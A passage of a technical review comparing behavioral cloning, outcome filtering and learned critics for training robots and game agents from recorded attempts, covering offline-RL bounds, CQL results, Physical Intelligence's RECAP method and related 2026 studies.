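The tests used MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, some with chance and some without. The agents differed only in how they trained their critics. In the games without chance, removing the luck terms made no difference, as expected from the theory, but removing the skill terms too made the agents much worse. In the games with chance, the full method did best, the version without luck terms came second, and the version with neither did worst. Tree Backup, an established method, matched the first two versions in the games without chance but did only slightly better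 than the version with neither in the games with chance. The agents collected new data as they learned, so these results support the estimates but not their use for filtering a fixed set of demonstrations.

### When a critic beats cloning

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, work out when a critic is worth having. They compare how far each method can fall short of the best policy, in tasks where the return is at most 1. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the limits are

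cloning: (C − 1)H/2 + SH/N

offline reinforcement learning with cautious estimates: √(CSH/N) + CSH/N

H is the length of the task, S the number of states and N the number of recorded steps. C measures how well the data cover the best policy's behavior. It is 1 if a perfect expert produced the data and rises as the data cover less of what the best policy does.

More data shrinks every term except the first in cloning's guarantee, which reflects the demonstrator's mistakes. With C = 1.02 and H = 40, that term is 0.4 regardless of the amount of data. If the demonstrations are perfect, the term disappears and cloning has the better guarantee. The researchers also prove that in the worst case no method can do better than about SH/N on such data.

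Filtered cloning falls in between. Keeping the top tenth of the data multiplies the second term by ten but can bring C closer to 1. If SH/N is 0.01, C is 1.02 and H is 40, the limit is 0.41 for cloning everything and 0.11 for the cautious critic. Filtered cloning has a limit of 0.10, about the same as the critic, if the filter leaves perfect demonstrations. This comparison shows why a simple filter is often hard to beat, but it is rough because it omits constants, and luck can let bad behavior through the filter.

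Kumar and colleagues prefer a critic in three situations. In the first, only a few states are critical, such as a narrow doorway, and many actions work well everywhere else. A critic can learn which actions are good enough, while a cloned policy is trained to reproduce every detail. In the second, the system will start from different situations than the demonstrator did. In the third, the task is long and the data are noisy, showing what happens around the best route as well as on it. The critic's possible loss can then grow with the square root of the task's length, √H, instead of with H, so a task four times as long doubles the loss instead of quadrupling it.

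A test of this used Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) on multi-stage robot tasks. The noisy data came from an imperfect scripted expert and included failures. Each method had the same amount of data.

| Task | Cloning expert data | CQL on expert data, untuned | CQL on expert data, tuned | CQL on noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
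| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The failures helped a lot here, but so did the tuning, which used only recorded data. Without tuning, CQL did no better than cloning on most tasks. Even tuned CQL did worse than cloning on human demonstrations of opening a door (79.1% versus 86.3%). The main experiments don't include filtered cloning. The nearest comparison is with a method that learns Q for the recorded policy and improves that policy only once. On seven Atari games with noisy data, this method did much worse than CQL, which improves the policy repeatedly.

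### Robots that learn from their own attempts

In *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), the company Physical Intelligence combines a critic with return conditioning. The system is a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Its training method, RECAP, repeats three steps:

1. The robot attempts a task. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
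2. A value model learns to predict V from all the data. Each step costs 1 and a failure costs much more, so V mostly reflects how long success will take.
3. The robot's model trains on all the data, with each action labeled "positive" or "negative" according to its estimated advantage. In use, the label is always "positive".

The advantage is the reward over the next few steps, plus V afterward, minus V before. If the predicted time remaining is 60 seconds, and two seconds later it is 50, the robot has gained eight seconds. Luck affects the label only if it occurs during those two seconds. People's corrections always count as positive.

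RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour in making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. In another test, the robot folded a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position that often led to mistakes. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues also trained on the same data with PPO and with advantage-weighted regression, which gives good actions more weight instead of labeling them. Both produced far fewer successes per hour than RECAP. None of the comparisons cloned only the successful attempts, so the results don't show how much of the gain would have come from a plain outcome filter.

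*VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) makes that comparison with a simulated robot that plays chess. The table gives success rates over 1,000 trials. Each model learned from 1,000 demonstrations, and all except the one in the first row also learned from 1,000 of the robot's own attempts.

| Training | Ordinary attempts | Coached attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the demonstrations only | 29.9% | – |
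| Cloning demonstrations and successful attempts | 32.9% | 28.9% |
| RECAP | 30.0% | 34.7% |

The difference between two of these rates has a typical error of about 2 points, even before counting variation between training runs. So the filter's lead on ordinary attempts could be chance, but RECAP's lead on coached attempts probably isn't. RECAP probably leads there because a coached attempt can contain a mistake, a correction and then a success. An outcome filter copies the mistake too, while RECAP can label it negative. Both methods mattered less than the number of demonstrations. In longer training runs, plain cloning's rate rose from 31.7% with 1,000 demonstrations to 60.2% with 10,000.

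RECAP depends heavily on its value model. In *ViVa* (2026), replacing this model with a better one raised average success on three real tasks from 63.3% to 80.0%, with the rest of the method unchanged. *SimPT* (2026) examines what happens when the value model memorizes its training attempts. If the model predicts exactly how long each recorded attempt took, its predictions already account for the progress made at each step, so every estimated advantage is close to zero and the labels are mostly noise. With labels designed to reduce this problem, a real robot plugged in a network cable in 24 of 25 trials, compared with 18 for standard RECAP. It succeeded in all 18 trials where standard RECAP did, plus six others. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this one-sided would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

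Other developers mix the approaches. In *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), the value model learns from successes and failures, but the policy trains only on successful attempts. In *RynnValue* (2026), "filtered" cloning means keeping the moments when a model detects progress toward the goal, whatever the attempt's final result. But finer selection isn't always better. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026) tested three robot models and found that, on average, filtering worked better with quality labels for short stretches of movement, while conditioning worked better with labels for whole attempts. Both results reversed for one of the models.

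### Choosing a method

Repeated attempts give the most reliable averages, because the error in the average shrinks predictably as the number of runs grows. They suit text, software and games, where a computer can restore an earlier state and easily run another attempt. If attempts can restart only from the beginning, group averages still correct for differences in difficulty, but separating good steps from bad ones takes many attempts.

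A critic makes more sense when reruns are impossible or expensive and the recordings are plentiful, of mixed quality and overlapping. It is most useful in long tasks, where flawless attempts are rare but each good action appears in some recording. Its errors don't necessarily average out, so engineers need a way to check it before relying on its choices. It also requires extra computing. Each round of RECAP took about 200 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, though running the value model during training added only 5–10% to the training time. People still had to label results, reset the scene and correct mistakes.

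Filtering by outcome needs none of this and works with any model that can learn by imitation. It is a good first choice when most demonstrations are already good, when tasks are short or involve little chance, or when developers can collect new attempts each round. It is also safer when there are too few failures to train a critic.

Judging actions by their average result doesn't solve every problem that filtering has. If the demonstrators could see the weather and the learner can't, a critic trained on their records also gives wrong estimates, and only the learner's own attempts can correct them. Those attempts don't help if the success test is wrong.
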